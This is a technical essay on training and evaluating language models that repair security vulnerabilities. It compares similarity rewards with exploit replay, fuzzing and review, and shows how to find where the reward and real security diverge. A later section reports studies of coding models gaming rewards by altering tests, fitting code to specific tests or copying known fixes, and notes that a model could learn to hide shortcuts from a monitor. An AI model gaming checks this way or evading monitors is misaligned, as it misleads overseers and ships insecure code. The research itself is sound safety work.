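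The weight makes no difference when every candidate fails the security check. The check then adds zero to all the scores, so a sum trains the model on resemblance alone. A product gives every candidate zero, and the model learns nothing. If a model repairs a vulnerability in 5% of its attempts, about two thirds of groups of eight contain no secure repair. For hard vulnerabilities, a developer has to choose between a signal that may reward near misses and no signal.

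Training methods can make the signal less sparse without rewarding similarity to a reference. SecureCodeRL, whose reward also combines a functional and a security term, gives partial credit for code that parses, runs or produces output. SRCode, the training method of Quan and colleagues, uses token-level rewards, so the security-relevant part of an output can count separately from the rest. Vul-R2 uses a learned verifier that needs no reference patch, but the result then depends even more on how well the verifier recognises a working fix.

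A strict condition also gives the checker's mistakes more influence. If the check in the table wrongly passed one unchanged copy, the product would be 0.89 for that copy and 0.51 for the rewrite, and their advantages would be +1.44 and +0.43. The condition prevents similarity from outweighing a vulnerability the checker detects, but when the checker misses one, similarity again determines which code the model learns to write.

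## How to measure security independently of the reward

A security check used in the reward is unreliable for evaluating the trained model, so researchers need checks that were not used in training. Every kind of check misses some flaws, and recent studies have measured how many wrong repairs several of them accept.

The function `set_price` shows why one check is not enough. Suppose the known exploit writes to position `count + 50`, well past the end of the list.

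| Version | Edit similarity | Stops the known exploit | Stops a write to position `count` | Still stores valid prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged vulnerable function | 0.81 | No | No | Yes |
| Check with `>` instead of `>=` | 0.97 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Assignment deleted | 0.65 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Correct check, worded differently | 0.86 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The check with the wrong operator has the highest similarity and stops the known exploit, so only a second attack exposes the error. Deleting the assignment stops every attack but leaves the function doing nothing, which only an ordinary test shows.

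### Static analysers

The simplest static analysers are signature scanners, which search a program's text for known bad patterns. More advanced ones, such as CodeQL, treat the program as a database and run queries for specific types of weakness. Neither kind needs an exploit, so both can detect flaws that never crash a program.

Rashidi (2026), in *Open-Source Intelligence for Code Provenance*, shows how a signature scanner can accept a bad repair. In this July 2026 study, language models were asked to fix 21 short vulnerable programs and produced 131 repairs. A repair counted as successful only if the insecure pattern was gone and the expected secure pattern was present. By that rule, 77% succeeded.

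In another 16%, the model removed the insecure pattern without adding the secure one. Rashidi's example is a repair that deletes a call to MD5, a hash function too weak for passwords, and stores the password in plain text. A scanner that searches for MD5 would not flag the new code, even though it is worse. Searching only for insecure patterns would have cleared about 93% of the repairs, and roughly one in six of those lacked the secure pattern.

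The models did best where the vulnerable code has a standard replacement. They repaired 27 of 28 SQL injections but only 6 of 13 path traversals, in which an attacker reaches files outside the intended directory. Fixing a path traversal usually means adding a missing check, as in `set_price`.

The 77% is only an estimate, because Rashidi's patterns are regular expressions. They can confirm that a program calls a strong hash function but not that it uses the result properly, and they can reject a valid fix that Rashidi did not anticipate.

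Analysers raise false alarms too, which is why the warnings that Farhad and Dass found on patched functions do not prove that flaws remained.

In *Guiding AI to Fix Its Own Flaws*, Yan, Vaidya and colleagues (2025) gave models CodeQL's warnings, asked for repairs, and then used CodeQL to judge the results. Their evaluation therefore lacks independence, as does SynthFix's use of Semgrep.

### Replaying a known exploit

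Exploit replay runs the original attack on the patched program. For memory errors, researchers usually compile the program with a sanitizer, a tool that reports illegal memory use as it happens.

*The History Is the Detector* (2026) requires the exploit to work before the patch, fail after it, and work again once the patch is removed. This control makes it less likely that a broken setup, rather than the patch, stopped the exploit. All 23 patches in the paper's small trial passed, but the paper does not treat this as a measure of correctness.

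A patch can block one exploit and leave others open. *P2Patch* (Iranmanesh, Moradi Sabet and colleagues, 2026) measured this with two language-model agents, one that repairs the program and one that attacks the repaired version. It tested 101 known vulnerabilities in C, C++ and Java projects. In 41% of runs, the attacker found a different working exploit for the same vulnerability after the patch had blocked the first.

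Patches written by people have the same problem. The Java library plexus-utils let a malicious archive write files outside the directory chosen for extraction. A 2016 fix required each file's path to begin with that directory's path. But if the directory is `/tmp/x/target`, the path `/tmp/x/target_EVIL/f` also passes this check, so an attacker could still write to a neighbouring directory. Replaying the original exploit would not have revealed this gap, which the developers closed more than nine years later.

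Some patches that pass replay damage the program. *CodeMechanic* (2026) describes a manual audit of 51 patches that passed replay. Of these, 17 broke intended functions, 17 blocked the reported memory access but left other problems that the developers had fixed, and 17 behaved like the developers' repair.

### PatchBench: fuzzing and tests of behaviour

*PATCHBENCH* (Shen, Li and colleagues, September 2026) measured how much exploit replay overstates success. It began with SEC-bench, an earlier set of 300 C and C++ repair tasks that tests patches only against the original exploit. OpenAI's coding agent Codex, running GPT-5.6 Sol, passed 97.3% of those tasks.

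One of the agent's patches was for a crash in mruby, an interpreter for the Ruby language. mruby's compiler had caused the crash by packing a function's arguments incorrectly. The agent added a type check where the crash occurred but did not fix the compiler. This stopped the exploit, but a similar operation on arrays could still read out of bounds, and some inputs made the program silently use the wrong arguments.

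To make such shortcuts less useful, Shen and colleagues built 213 new tasks from ARVO's reproducible vulnerabilities. They chose flaws that the developers had fixed outside the functions named in the crash report. They then moved each flaw into a newer version of its project, rewrote the surrounding code, and corrected the reference patch by hand.

Their checks rely on fuzzing, which runs a program on large numbers of automatically varied inputs. One fuzzer stays close to the path of the original exploit, and another explores the program more widely. Each runs for ten minutes on the vulnerable program. A patch has to meet four conditions:

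- It stops the original exploit and every related crashing input that the fuzzers found.
- It causes no new sanitizer errors on harmless inputs.
- It gives the same output on harmless inputs as the program with the reference patch.
- It passes every project test that the program with the reference patch passes.

The table shows four of the 11 agents and the average for all of them. "Preserves behaviour" combines the last three conditions.

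| Agent | Stops original exploit | Stops related inputs too | Preserves behaviour | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.2% | 81.7% | 70.9% | 59.2% |
| OpenHands with GPT-5 | 96.2% | 70.0% | 56.8% | 42.3% |
| OpenHands with Gemini 3.5 Flash | 77.9% | 61.0% | 64.8% | 44.1% |
| RoboDuck | 46.5% | 39.9% | 51.6% | 29.6% |
| Average of all 11 | 83.1% | 65.9% | 63.4% | 45.3% |

About 45% of the patches that stopped the original exploit failed at least one other condition, and about a fifth failed on a related crashing input. Replaying the original exploit also hid differences between agents. Codex and OpenHands with GPT-5 were one point apart on that test but almost 17 points apart on tasks solved.

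Codex wrote 81 patches that stopped the exploit but failed the other checks. In 41 of them, it added an incomplete guard near the crash, such as a bounds check or an early return. Many human security patches contain lines like these, so a similarity reward could easily reinforce them in the wrong place. Another agent, Buttercup, stopped an overflow in a network-analysis library by deleting the whole block that extracted information about encrypted connections.

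Developers' regression tests catch some of this damage, but they cover only the behaviour someone thought to test. The comparison of outputs lowered the average share of solved tasks by 8.1 points, because about 15% of the patches that passed every other check, including the project's tests, changed the program's output. Shen and colleagues inspected all 18 Codex patches that failed only this comparison and found that every one was wrong.

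The same weakness appears with ordinary bugs. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports an audit of 877 patches that had passed a benchmark's chosen tests. When the auditors ran a broader set of the developers' tests, 68 of the patches (8%) failed.

Fuzzing also misses some flaws. A manual review of patches that met all of PatchBench's conditions found that about 7% of those from Codex and from Atlantis, another agent, only partly fixed the root cause. Ten minutes of fuzzing cannot reach every path through a large program, and a sanitizer does not report flaws that cause no memory error, such as SQL injection.

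### Expert review and language-model judges

Expert reviewers can look for the cause of a flaw instead of waiting for a crash. Li, Shezan and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, found that 56 of 79 papers on vulnerability repair used manual checks. In a typical procedure, such as the one in *DynaFix* (2025), two reviewers independently compare each test-passing patch with the developer's patch, then discuss their disagreements.

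Review finds errors that automatic checks miss. Shen and colleagues cite a study of two systems in the AI Cyber Challenge, a US government competition. Of the systems' patches that passed every automatic check, 16–38% were still semantically incorrect.

However, reviewers cannot always decide whether a patch is correct. The audit described by Wu and colleagues also compared patches with the developers' fixes on generated inputs and found differences in 260 of the 877. Reviewers examined 77 of these, judging 22 wrong and 4 correct and leaving 51 uncertain. Requiring them to label every patch right or wrong would have hidden most of that uncertainty.

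Human-written patches can also be wrong. Li and colleagues cite an earlier finding that about 12% of security patches are defective, with 7% failing to fix the flaw fully and 5% introducing a new one. A reviewer who only checks whether a patch matches the human one, as SeCuRepair's raters did, will approve a copy of a defective fix.

Language-model judges are much faster than experts, but neither GPT-4 nor SecCoderX's detector could reliably tell vulnerable functions from patched ones. *SlicePatch* warns that even a vote among several models can be unreliable when nobody runs the patch. Before using a judge, researchers should measure its error rate on known pairs of vulnerable and patched functions.

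### When the test setup is wrong

A check can also reject valid repairs. PatchEval's *A New Benchmark for Evaluating LLMs / Agents on Patching Real-World Vulnerabilities* (2025) covers 230 vulnerabilities. Its maintainers revised the exploit tests in July 2026 because some were tied too closely to one fix. This error matters especially for models trained on similarity, because a test that accepts only the developer's approach favours a model trained to imitate the developer. Such a test is not independent of the reward, even if the model never saw it.

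Other setups accept unrepaired code. *ExploreRepair* (2026) excluded 5 of the 40 vulnerabilities in a C and C++ benchmark because their exploit tests already passed on the vulnerable program. A model that returned its input unchanged would have scored perfectly on those five. Failed builds and test timeouts can cause similar errors if researchers count the absence of a crash as a success. Iranmanesh and colleagues avoid this by recording such results as inconclusive.

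*Decided or Open?* (2026) offers a simple way to find wrongful rejections. Language models often reproduce the developer's fix exactly. If the whole fix lies inside the function that the model rewrote, the copy should compile and pass, so the share of these copies recorded as failures estimates how often the evaluation setup rejects correct patches. Models trained on similarity should produce many exact copies for this test.

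### When resemblance is a warning

PatchBench also uses similarity, but Shen and colleagues treat a very close match as a sign of memorisation rather than success. Many vulnerabilities and their fixes are public, so a model may have seen the fix during its original training.

Their score, DiffBLEU, adapts CodeBLEU to patches:

$$\text{DiffBLEU} = 0.3\,\text{BLEU} + 0.3\,\text{BLEU}_{\text{weight}} + 0.2\,\text{Match}_{\text{ast}} + 0.2\,\text{Match}_{\text{df}}$$

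The two BLEU terms compare only the changed lines. They treat added and removed lines separately and ignore comments and the exact values of strings and numbers. The other two terms compare the structure and data flow of the code that the change depends on. Shen and colleagues count a patch as memorised if it scores above 0.75.

| Model | Alone, on SEC-bench | As an agent, on SEC-bench | As an agent, on PatchBench |
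|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 8.3% | 22.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 10.7% | 27.7% | 1.4% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 13.0% | 24.3% | 0.9% |

When the models ran as agents that could explore the whole project and test their patches, on average about 25% of their SEC-bench patches exceeded the threshold. Shen and colleagues suggest that the extra context helps a model recall the original fix. But an agent that understands the program better may also write the same fix without recalling it, particularly when the natural repair is a single bounds check.

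To validate DiffBLEU, three security researchers labelled patches as similar or not similar to the developer's. A threshold set on one sample of 100 tasks gave no false positives on a second sample. This shows that DiffBLEU detects close resemblance, but not that it detects memorization, because the researchers could not observe whether a model had remembered the developer's patch.

The drop to almost zero on PatchBench is more suggestive because rewriting the code makes the old patch harder to reuse. But the new tasks are also harder in other ways, and about 40% of the agents' patches scored zero because they changed entirely different places from the reference.

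Codex solved 126 PatchBench tasks, and none of its patches scored above 0.75 for similarity to the reference patch. A repair can therefore pass strong checks without closely resembling the reference.

To tell learning from recall, a study can compare the model before and after similarity training on two sets of vulnerabilities. The first contains flaws whose fixes the model could have seen. The second contains flaws disclosed after its training data ended, or old ones moved into rewritten code. Vals AI, for example, tests models on vulnerabilities collected after an earlier benchmark's period. If similarity rises after training, the change in security on each set suggests a different explanation:

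| Security on fixes the model could have seen | Security on new or rewritten cases | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Improves | Improves | The model has learned to repair |
| Improves | Does not improve | The model recalls known fixes |
| Does not improve | Does not improve | The model imitates how fixes look |

Researchers need to compare the trained model with the same model before training, because new cases may be harder. They also need to remove copies of the test functions from the training data, because such copies inflated VulRepair's results.

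### A minimum standard

Studies of similarity-trained models need at least two different kinds of security check, neither used in training, and a test that the program still works. Exploit replay and fuzzing are a weak pair because both usually detect a flaw only when the program crashes. Combining either one with static analysis or expert review covers more kinds of error.

The functional test is essential. noze's *Model-generated patches* summarises a study in which 46.1% of patches fixed the flaw, but more than two fifths of those also changed the program's behaviour.

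The main result should be the secure rate, calculated output by output:

$$\text{secure rate} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} a_i\, b_i\, f_i$$

Here aᵢ and bᵢ are 1 if output i passes the first and second security checks, fᵢ is 1 if the program still works, and each is 0 otherwise. Separate averages don't show how many outputs meet all three conditions. In PatchBench, 65.9% of attempts passed the security checks and 63.4% preserved behaviour, but only 45.3% did both.

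A report should then include, for the model before and after similarity training:

- the secure rate, with the number of cases and of inconclusive results;
- the similarity score on the same outputs;
- the copy baseline for both measures;
- who or what supplied each verdict, and whether the model or its developers saw the check during training.

The copy baseline should have a secure rate of zero, so any unchanged function that passes reveals a fault in the checks.

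Even a small set of runnable cases is informative. *Benchmarking Automated Security Patch Backporting* (2026) studies tools that adapt an existing fix to another version of a program. Only 45 of its 634 cases had everything needed to run both an exploit and a developer test. On those 45, the researchers counted 36 successes for one tool, PortGPT, both when they judged by agreement with the reference and when they ran the code. The two methods differed on only two cases. Agreement with the reference was a good predictor of the result of running the code there, probably because the tool starts from a fix that already works.

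Small test sets limit what a study can conclude. With 213 tasks and a secure rate near 50%, the standard error of the difference between two independent results is about 5 percentage points. Testing both models on the same tasks and comparing them task by task usually reduces that error.

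## How to find the point where score and security part

A secure rate describes one version of a model. Researchers have to measure both the similarity score and security as they optimize more strongly for the score, to find where the two stop rising together, if they ever did. The cheapest tests need no training, so a developer can reject a bad reward before paying for a training run.

### The covariance test

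Take the starting model and a few dozen vulnerabilities that researchers can rebuild and attack. For each vulnerability, sample m candidate repairs and record two numbers for each candidate. R is its similarity reward. S is 1 if it counts towards the secure rate and 0 otherwise. Then compute the covariance for each vulnerability and average the results:

$$\text{Cov}(R,S) = \frac{1}{m-1}\sum_{i=1}^{m}(R_i - \bar R)(S_i - \bar S)$$

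A positive value means that secure repairs tend to score higher than insecure repairs of the same function. The sign also predicts which way training will first move security. Suppose training makes each output y more probable in proportion to an exponential of its reward:

$$\pi_\lambda(y) = \frac{\pi_0(y)\,e^{\lambda R(y)}}{Z(\lambda)} \qquad Z(\lambda) = \sum_y \pi_0(y)\,e^{\lambda R(y)}$$

Here π₀ is the starting model and λ is the strength of the optimisation. This is the policy that maximises the average reward minus a KL penalty with weight 1/λ. Its secure rate is

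$$E_\lambda[S] = \frac{\sum_y \pi_0(y)\,e^{\lambda R(y)}\,S(y)}{Z(\lambda)}$$

Differentiating the numerator brings down a factor of R, and so does differentiating Z. The quotient rule then gives

$$\frac{d}{d\lambda}E_\lambda[S] = E_\lambda[RS] - E_\lambda[R]\,E_\lambda[S] = \text{Cov}_\lambda(R,S)$$

If the covariance is negative under the starting model, the first step of optimisation lowers the secure rate. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) proves a closely related result for a method that samples several outputs and favours the high-scoring ones. They use each score's percentile instead of the score.

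The covariance has to come from candidates for the same function. Pooling candidates for different functions can reverse its sign, as in the earlier example of an easy and a hard vulnerability.

The sign can change as optimisation continues. The table applies the formula to two groups of candidates from the earlier worked examples. The first group has two unchanged copies, a near-copy and a secure rewrite. The second has the reference patch in place of one of the copies.

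| Strength λ | Secure rate without the reference patch | Secure rate with the reference patch |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 50% |
| 2 | 14% | 47% |
| 5 | 5% | 50% |
| 10 | 1% | 63% |
| 20 | 0% | 85% |

Both groups start with a negative covariance. In the first, security falls and never recovers. In the second, it dips slightly and then rises, because the reference patch has the highest score and eventually gets most of the probability. A negative covariance at the start is therefore a warning, but it doesn't establish that security will end up lower, particularly if the model already sometimes produces the human fix.

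A reward can correlate with the true goal before training and stop doing so during it. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) studied rewards that correlate with the true goal under an ordinary starting policy, such as average vehicle speed as a stand-in for short commutes in a traffic simulator. In all four of its realistic settings, which included training a language model on human feedback, optimising the reward broke the correlation and produced a policy worse than the starting one. A positive covariance before training is therefore a reason to continue, but not evidence enough that security will keep rising with the score. Researchers should repeat the test on later versions of the model, because the derivative at any λ depends on the covariance under the policy at that λ.

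The formula also assumes that training can adjust the probability of each output separately. A real network uses the same weights for every function, so what it learns from one repair affects its other repairs, and the actual change in security may differ from the formula's result.

A vulnerability contributes nothing if its candidates are all secure or all insecure, so small samples are often uninformative for hard cases. If 5% of a model's repairs are secure, a sample of 64 candidates has a 96% chance of including at least one secure repair. Fifty vulnerabilities with 64 candidates each require 3,200 security checks, compared with the roughly 819,000 outputs that SWE-RL scored in training.

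### Selecting the best of n

A stronger test applies best-of-n selection, which Stiennon and colleagues used on summaries, to the same 3,200 outputs. Researchers keep the highest-scoring of n candidates for each vulnerability and measure how the secure rate changes as n grows.

Drawing new samples for every n would be wasteful. With N candidates sorted from lowest to highest score, the average over all possible subsets of size n is

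$$\hat S(n) = \sum_{i=n}^{N}\frac{\binom{i-1}{n-1}}{\binom{N}{n}}\,S_{(i)}$$

where S₍ᵢ₎ is the security result of the candidate in position i. The fraction is the probability that this candidate is the best in a random subset. Unchanged copies all have the same score, so the researchers should put ties in random order. With 64 candidates there is only one subset of size 64, which makes the last point of the curve the noisiest. For 50 vulnerabilities and a secure rate near 50%, its standard error is about 7 percentage points.

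Selecting the best of n moves the output distribution away from the starting model by

$$\text{KL} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

For n = 64, this is 3.17 nats (the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms), or less if there are ties. Going further quickly requires many more samples, with 10 nats taking about 60,000 per prompt. A training run can move much further than 3 nats, so if security has fallen by the time n reaches 64, that is strong evidence against the reward, while a rise leaves the later stages of training untested.

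Khalaf and colleagues argue that the curve has at most one turning point. Security would then rise steadily, fall steadily, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. They state the theorem for any bounded measure of true quality, which is too broad. Suppose a model's outputs, ranked by similarity, are secure in the lowest 14% (rewrites), insecure up to the 95th percentile (copies and rough attempts), secure up to the 99.9th (close matches to the human fix), and insecure in the top 0.1% (near-perfect copies of the fix with a wrong operator). Selection then gives these results:

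| n | Secure rate of the selected output |
|---|---|
| 1 | 19% |
| 2 | 12% |
| 64 | 90% |
| 1,000 | 37% |

The theorem holds for best-of-n if security changes direction at most once as the score rises. The curve here changes direction twice, and nobody knows in advance whether a similarity score will meet the condition. Testing many values of n is therefore safer than testing two and assuming the shape of the curve between them.

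When the curve has a single peak, Khalaf and colleagues' HedgeTune algorithm can find it from outputs scored by both the reward and a trusted measure. In one test, they made a reward misleading for only the top 5% of 60,000 responses to a prompt. With about 50 or more samples, selecting less greedily at the tuned strength gave a true reward about 10% higher than always taking the top-scoring response. When the reward disagreed with true quality throughout, the best setting ignored the reward.

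### Reward and security during training

If a reward passes both tests, researchers train a model with it and save checkpoints at regular intervals. Each checkpoint repairs the same held-out vulnerabilities. Researchers then plot its average similarity reward and its secure rate against its KL divergence from the starting model. They can estimate this divergence by sampling outputs from the checkpoint, subtracting the starting model's log-probability for each output from the checkpoint's, and averaging the results.

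This method comes from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They wanted to know how far a developer can optimise a model against a reward model before its answers get worse. Collecting enough human ratings was too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. They used it to label pairs of answers, then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. Finally, they optimised GPT-3 models against the smaller reward models and scored the answers with the large one.

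The smaller models' scores kept rising, while the large model's score rose and then fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, this curve fitted the change in true score under reinforcement learning:

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\log d)$$

The coefficient a describes the early gain and b how quickly it erodes. Setting the derivative, a − b log d − b, to zero puts the peak at

$$d^* = e^{a/b - 1}$$

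For a = 1 and b = 0.4, the peak is at d = 4.48, or about 20 nats. The next table follows the same curve further:

| KL divergence (nats) | Gain in true score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 1.45 |
| 20 | 1.79 |
| 64 | 1.35 |
| 148 | 0.00 |

By a KL of 64 nats, a quarter of the peak gain has been lost. Gao and colleagues found that without a KL penalty, KL grows roughly with the square of the number of training steps. Checkpoints saved at equal step intervals are therefore roughly evenly spaced in d, which suits the curve.

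Best-of-n followed a different curve, d(a − bd), with its own coefficients. Gao and colleagues chose that form using data up to 1,000 samples, and it predicted the results for up to 60,000. Reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n to reach the same reward, so a fall at 3 nats in the pre-test does not imply one at 3 nats in training. The two methods looked much more alike when the researchers plotted true score against reward instead of KL. A developer should therefore compare the pre-test with the training run at equal similarity scores.

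A KL penalty did not raise the peak true score. In these experiments, the true score depended only on how far the model had moved, and the penalty had much the same effect as stopping early. At a given distance, it raised the reward model's score without measurably raising the true score. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that a penalty can guarantee an improvement if the reward correlates with the true goal, but they prefer a penalty that measures distance with the χ² divergence instead of KL and compares the situations the policy reaches as well as its actions. With either penalty, a developer still needs to measure security to set the penalty's strength.

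In September 2026, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, revised the theory to include the amount of data behind the reward model. If M is the number of preference comparisons and K the KL budget, the achievable gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\ K)}$$

Once K exceeds about log M, moving further from the starting model gives no extra benefit and risks over-optimisation. More data helps slowly, since by this rule going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the achievable gain by about 40%. Aouad and colleagues tested the rule over that range, with a 70-billion-parameter model as the judge and 8,192 answers to each of 128 prompts. The rule fitted well, although a plain log M fitted almost as well for their smallest reward model. They selected or reweighted existing answers and did not train a policy.

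Both studies used learned reward models, so these curves are untested on fixed similarity scores. There is reason to expect a difference, because edit similarity isn't trained on preference comparisons and so has no counterpart to M. A learned reward model may also give its highest score to nonsense, whereas edit similarity reaches 1 only for the reference patch. Extreme optimisation on the training functions would therefore lead to the human fix, and security could fall and then recover. New functions don't have this protection, because the model has no reference to reproduce. The protection is also weaker for scores that ignore additions, because many outputs can then come close to the maximum.

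It makes sense to plot the measured points before fitting a curve, because Gao and colleagues' curve would describe them badly if security falls and then rises.

### Probes that identify the cause

A training curve shows when security stops improving but not why. Small, controlled edits to the code help show whether the cause is indifference, meaning that the score barely distinguishes secure from insecure code, or whether it is over-optimisation or metric gaming.

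The most direct probe removes only the security line from a good repair and rescores it. The fall means little by itself, so researchers should compare it with the effect of harmless edits. These are the edit similarities for the patched `set_price`:

| Edit to the reference patch | Still secure? | Edit similarity |
|---|---|---|
| None | Yes | 1.00 |
| Add the irrelevant line `int unused = 0;` | Yes | 0.94 |
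| Rename `i`, `count` and `value` throughout | Yes | 0.78 |
| Delete the bounds check | No | 0.81 |

Renaming three variables lowers the score more than deleting the check that makes the function safe. Edit similarity is therefore largely insensitive to security here, and you can see this without a training run. The problem gets worse as functions get longer, and deleting the same 12-token check from a 200-token function would lower the score by only 0.03.

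After training, renaming variables can help explain why the reward rose between two checkpoints while security fell. Researchers can replace the variable names in both the outputs and the references with standard ones, then recompute the scores. If the later checkpoint no longer scores higher, the extra reward came from matching names, which is typical of over-optimisation. They can also rename variables in the input, as Yang and colleagues did with SeCuRepair, and check whether the secure rate falls. A large fall means that the model's repairs depend on familiar names.

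Researchers can use irrelevant code to test whether a model is gaming the score. Before training, they add useless statements to a repair to see whether the score penalises them. After training, they remove any statements in the model's repairs that don't affect what the program does. If the reward drops while the program's behaviour stays the same, the model was earning reward with padding.

The share of unchanged copies is the easiest quantity to track because it needs no security check. If it rises together with the reward, the model is earning reward by copying code instead of repairing it. If it falls and the secure rate stays flat, the model has replaced copies with edits that don't make the code secure, and the score probably doesn't distinguish those edits from working repairs.

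| Result | Most likely cause |
|---|---|
| Deleting the check costs no more than renaming, and the covariance is near zero or negative from the start | Indifference |
| Copies become rarer, the reward rises, and the secure rate never moves | Indifference |
| Security first rises with the reward and then falls, and the later reward disappears once names are standardised | Over-optimisation |
| The reward drops when useless statements are removed | Metric gaming |
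| Unchanged copies become more common as the reward rises | Metric gaming |

A gap between score and security can have more than one cause. If the score doesn't fall when a security check is missing, the model can also game it, and it may start padding its output only after it has used up easier ways to raise the score. It is still necessary to read a random sample of outputs from each checkpoint, because the probes only find the kinds of failure they were designed to test.

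### How many cases a comparison needs

Small changes in security are hard to detect. To tell a secure rate p₁ from p₂ with 80% power and a two-sided 5% test, each checkpoint needs about

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

independent cases. For 40% and 35%, this is about 1,470. A fall from 40% to 30% takes only about 350. With 213 tasks, the size of PatchBench, two independent groups would have to differ by about 13 percentage points.

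Testing both checkpoints on the same vulnerabilities reduces the number needed, because only the cases where their results differ provide information about the change. If repairs go from secure to insecure for 10% of the vulnerabilities and the other way for 5%, about 470 vulnerabilities are enough to detect the same 5-point fall. Sampling more repairs for each vulnerability makes each measurement more precise but is no substitute for testing more vulnerabilities, since repairs of one function tend to succeed or fail together.

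Testing ten checkpoints on 1,470 vulnerabilities requires 14,700 checks, less than 2% of the outputs in a training run as long as SWE-RL's. The highest of ten noisy results will usually be higher than the true peak, so researchers should use one set of vulnerabilities to choose the checkpoint and report its secure rate on another.

### Detecting reward exploitation in code

Several groups studied how to detect models that exploit their rewards when writing code in 2026. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, January 2026) introduced TRACE, a benchmark of 517 records of coding sessions. About half of the records contain one or more of 54 kinds of exploit, such as changing a test or writing code for specific test cases. Claude Opus 4.5 generated the sessions, and three software engineers reviewed them.

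The best detector, GPT-5.2, had an F1 score of 45% when it saw one session at a time and 63% when it could compare several. F1 also depends on false alarms, so these figures are not the share of exploits found, although Deshpande and colleagues call them a detection rate. Claude Opus 4.5 raised no false alarms on single sessions but missed most of the exploits. All the models were better at recognising mechanical tricks, such as altered tests, than exploits that require understanding what the code is for. Newer models may do better.

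Comparing repairs is useful with similarity rewards because GRPO already produces a group of repairs for each function, so a reviewer could read the whole group together instead of judging each repair alone. But detectors that look for tampering may not notice a near miss such as `>` for `>=`, because it looks like an honest mistake.

*The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, June 2026), a study of rewards for coding agents, shows the score diverging from the real result during training. The team rewarded a model for passing tests, and the model sometimes passed by taking shortcuts, such as finding the original fix online. In a run without monitoring, the pass rate stayed high late in training while the share of problems solved without a shortcut fell sharply.

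They then added a monitor that reads the record of each attempt and penalises suspected shortcuts. The table averages three versions of SWE-bench, and the last column adds the other two:

| Training | Solved without a shortcut | Solved with a shortcut | Total pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the monitor | 40.22% | 28.57% | 68.79% |
| With the monitor | 60.53% | 0.56% | 61.09% |

The model without the monitor looks almost 8 points better on pass rate alone. The size of the improvement is less certain, because the same monitor set the penalties and classified solutions as clean. A model that learned to hide shortcuts from the monitor would also score well.

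In *HACKTRACE*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) read the model's internal activity as it writes code to detect shortcuts. Their October study used 173,561 coding attempts by Qwen3-8B. Given two attempts at the same problem, one with a shortcut and one without, their best detector ranked the one with the shortcut higher 99.7% of the time. Detectors trained only on successful exploits did badly at recognising failed attempts, which suggests labelling what the model tried to do as well as whether it worked. Using the method as a penalty in GRPO reduced the share of passing solutions that relied on cheating from 82–91% to 1–5%.

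These studies mainly concern rewards based on tests. A similarity reward runs no tests, so a model has none to alter or memorise, and the main warning signs that the monitors look for would be absent. But researchers can still use the same method with a similarity reward, keeping a stricter measure outside the reward and tracking both throughout training.

### The experiment that would answer the question

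No published study has trained the same model on the same vulnerabilities with a similarity reward and with a security reward, then compared secure rates throughout training. The design would be straightforward. Let R be the similarity to the reference patch. Let C be 1 if a repair stops the known exploit and F be 1 if it passes the project's tests, with both 0 otherwise. The experiment would compare three rewards:

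| Condition | Reward |
|---|---|
| Similarity | R |
| Security check | C × F |
| Gated similarity | C × F × R |

All three conditions would start from the same model and use the same functions, number of candidates and training steps. The security condition includes F to rule out empty code. A fourth model, trained by supervised fine-tuning on the same patches, would show whether reinforcement learning on similarity adds anything to imitation. Each condition needs at least three runs with different random seeds, since several comparisons discussed earlier used only one.

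*Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) provides a model for the evaluation. It trained four language models for 500 GRPO steps on programming problems, using an evaluator with known loopholes as the reward. It used a strict evaluator only for auditing and measured pass rates under both. The vulnerability experiment would use exploit replay and the project's tests as the training evaluator. The strict evaluator would consist of new attacks, a different kind of security check and additional functional tests.

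ARVO's 6,138 reproducible vulnerabilities would be enough for training and for a test set of 1,470, although splitting them by project would leave fewer fully independent cases. Three training passes over 1,000 vulnerabilities, with eight candidate repairs each time, produce 24,000 repairs. If each repair takes two minutes to build and attack, checking them all takes 800 machine-hours per run. Caching the unchanged parts of each build would reduce that time.

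If the similarity model's secure rate rises as far as the security model's, similarity is a good substitute where nobody can run the code. If it rises only as far as the supervised model's, the reward has added nothing beyond imitation. If it rises and then falls, while the security model's rate does not fall, the start of the fall would be the point where score and security diverge. If it stays flat while the security model's rate improves, the similarity score was unrelated to security from the start.

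The gated condition tests only whether rewarding similarity helps among repairs that pass the security check. If it beats the security check alone on the strict evaluation, the human patches contain useful information that one exploit and a set of tests don't capture. If it does worse, rewarding similarity is harmful even among those repairs, perhaps because it discourages sound fixes that differ from the developer's.
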